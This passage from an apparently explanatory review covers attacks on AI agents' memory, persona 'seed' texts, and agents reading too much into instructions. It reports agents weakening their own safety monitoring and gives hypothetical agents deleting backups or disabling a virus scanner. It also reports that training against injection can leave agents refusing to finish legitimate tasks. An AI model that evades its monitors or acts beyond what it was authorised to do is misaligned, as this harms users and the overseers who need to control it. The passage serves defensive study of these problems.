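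These rates come from planted text that the researchers improved by trial and error. When they used a cruder method from earlier research, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory only 4.2% of the time. The table therefore shows what a determined attacker could achieve, which may be far more than an ordinary advertiser does. Memories meant to change an agent's actions were also harder to plant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of them, though GPT-5.5 saved 91.5%.

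The software that manages the memories also affects how often planted text is retrieved. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared five memory systems. Two retrieved planted text in over 80% of later tasks, while a third, Graphiti, did so in 33%.

If a false memory about a user's favourite brand leads the assistant to recommend that brand, the output treats the brand as a favourite even though the memory is still false about the user. Planted memories work partly because saving a text changes where it seems to come from. On a web page, "this company is a trusted source" is an outsider's claim. Once the assistant has saved it, the software presents it alongside facts the user really supplied, which gives it a standing that nobody entitled to grant has granted.

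### Texts said to awaken a persona

In 2025, people began sharing short "seed" texts that supposedly awaken a hidden character in a chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a blog post based on a search through hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes characters that share an interest in spirals, mysticism and their own consciousness. It also reports that a few of the seeds, when tried on ChatGPT 5, produced such a character about half the time.

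The trial was informal. The author judged the results by their general feel, and the post reports no runs with a control text. A useful control would contain the same imagery without announcing an awakening. Even a careful trial with the same result would support only the claim that the seeds change how a chatbot writes. The Bayesian account explains such a change without a hidden character, because a mystical opening is evidence that a mystical dialogue will follow. "You are awake now" can therefore become true of a chatbot's style, but the claim that something was asleep remains unsupported.

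A chatbot's report that a seed message has worked is weak evidence that it did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several conversations. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". But the message was in the context when the chatbot wrote this, so the message itself may have prompted the report.

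Users can also misjudge whether a character has persisted. In 18 of Fraile Navarro's sessions, the assistant seemed to recover after the user corrected it. When asked who was speaking, it answered as Paul in one of those 18 sessions and in all 17 sessions where the software had kept sending Paul's description.

### When an instruction becomes permission for more

Models can also read too much into instructions from people who are entitled to give them. If a user asks an agent to free some disk space, the agent might take this valid request as permission to delete the user's backups, which it isn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*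 (2026), OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The cases therefore can't show how often models read too much into valid instructions.

### What delegated authority protects, and what it costs

To guard against both planted text and overextended instructions, an agent can follow a text only as far as someone with the authority to do so has allowed. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following its README, the file of instructions that comes with it, the agent may follow the README for the installation. The user's request doesn't authorise the agent to switch off the computer's virus scanner, or to let the README determine which products it recommends next month, regardless of any claims in the README about its own importance.

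For saved memories, this means recording each one's source, so that a claim from a web page is not later treated as the user's own preference. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the software around a model greatly affects how many planted memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all of them in its usual setup, but fewer when the researchers handled documents and memories as they did for Claude or Gemini.

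They also tested warnings in the system prompt. The best-worded warning reduced the share of planted memories that Kimi K2.6 saved from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the researchers adapted the planted text to the warning, the share rose to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case.

The simplest defence is to ignore all instructions in outside documents, but users sometimes want an agent to follow one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works on defences and concluded that most defences cannot support such tasks. An agent that never follows instructions in documents would refuse to follow the README even though the user had asked it to. An assistant that never saves anything from a document could not save the date on an invitation when its user asked.

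Training a model to resist planted instructions can have the same drawback. *RAISED* (2026) reports that models trained this way may leave a task unfinished when they need guidance from a tool's output to complete it. Two common training methods also changed Gemma-4-12B's answers to questions that contained no attack, although the study does not establish that the answers got worse.

*LivePI* (2026) tested a two-layer defence on 123 ordinary tasks and found that it rarely interrupted the agent's work. Of the agent's 899 tool calls, the defence stopped 8 for review and blocked one. These counts don't show whether the agent overlooked a document it should have followed.

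Delegation can preserve these uses, because the user's request specifies which document the agent should follow and why. But it doesn't protect the user if that document is wrong. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* found that delegated authority made Claude rely more on both true and false claims. A user who tells an agent to follow a README still needs a way to check the README, such as running the program first on a computer that holds nothing important.
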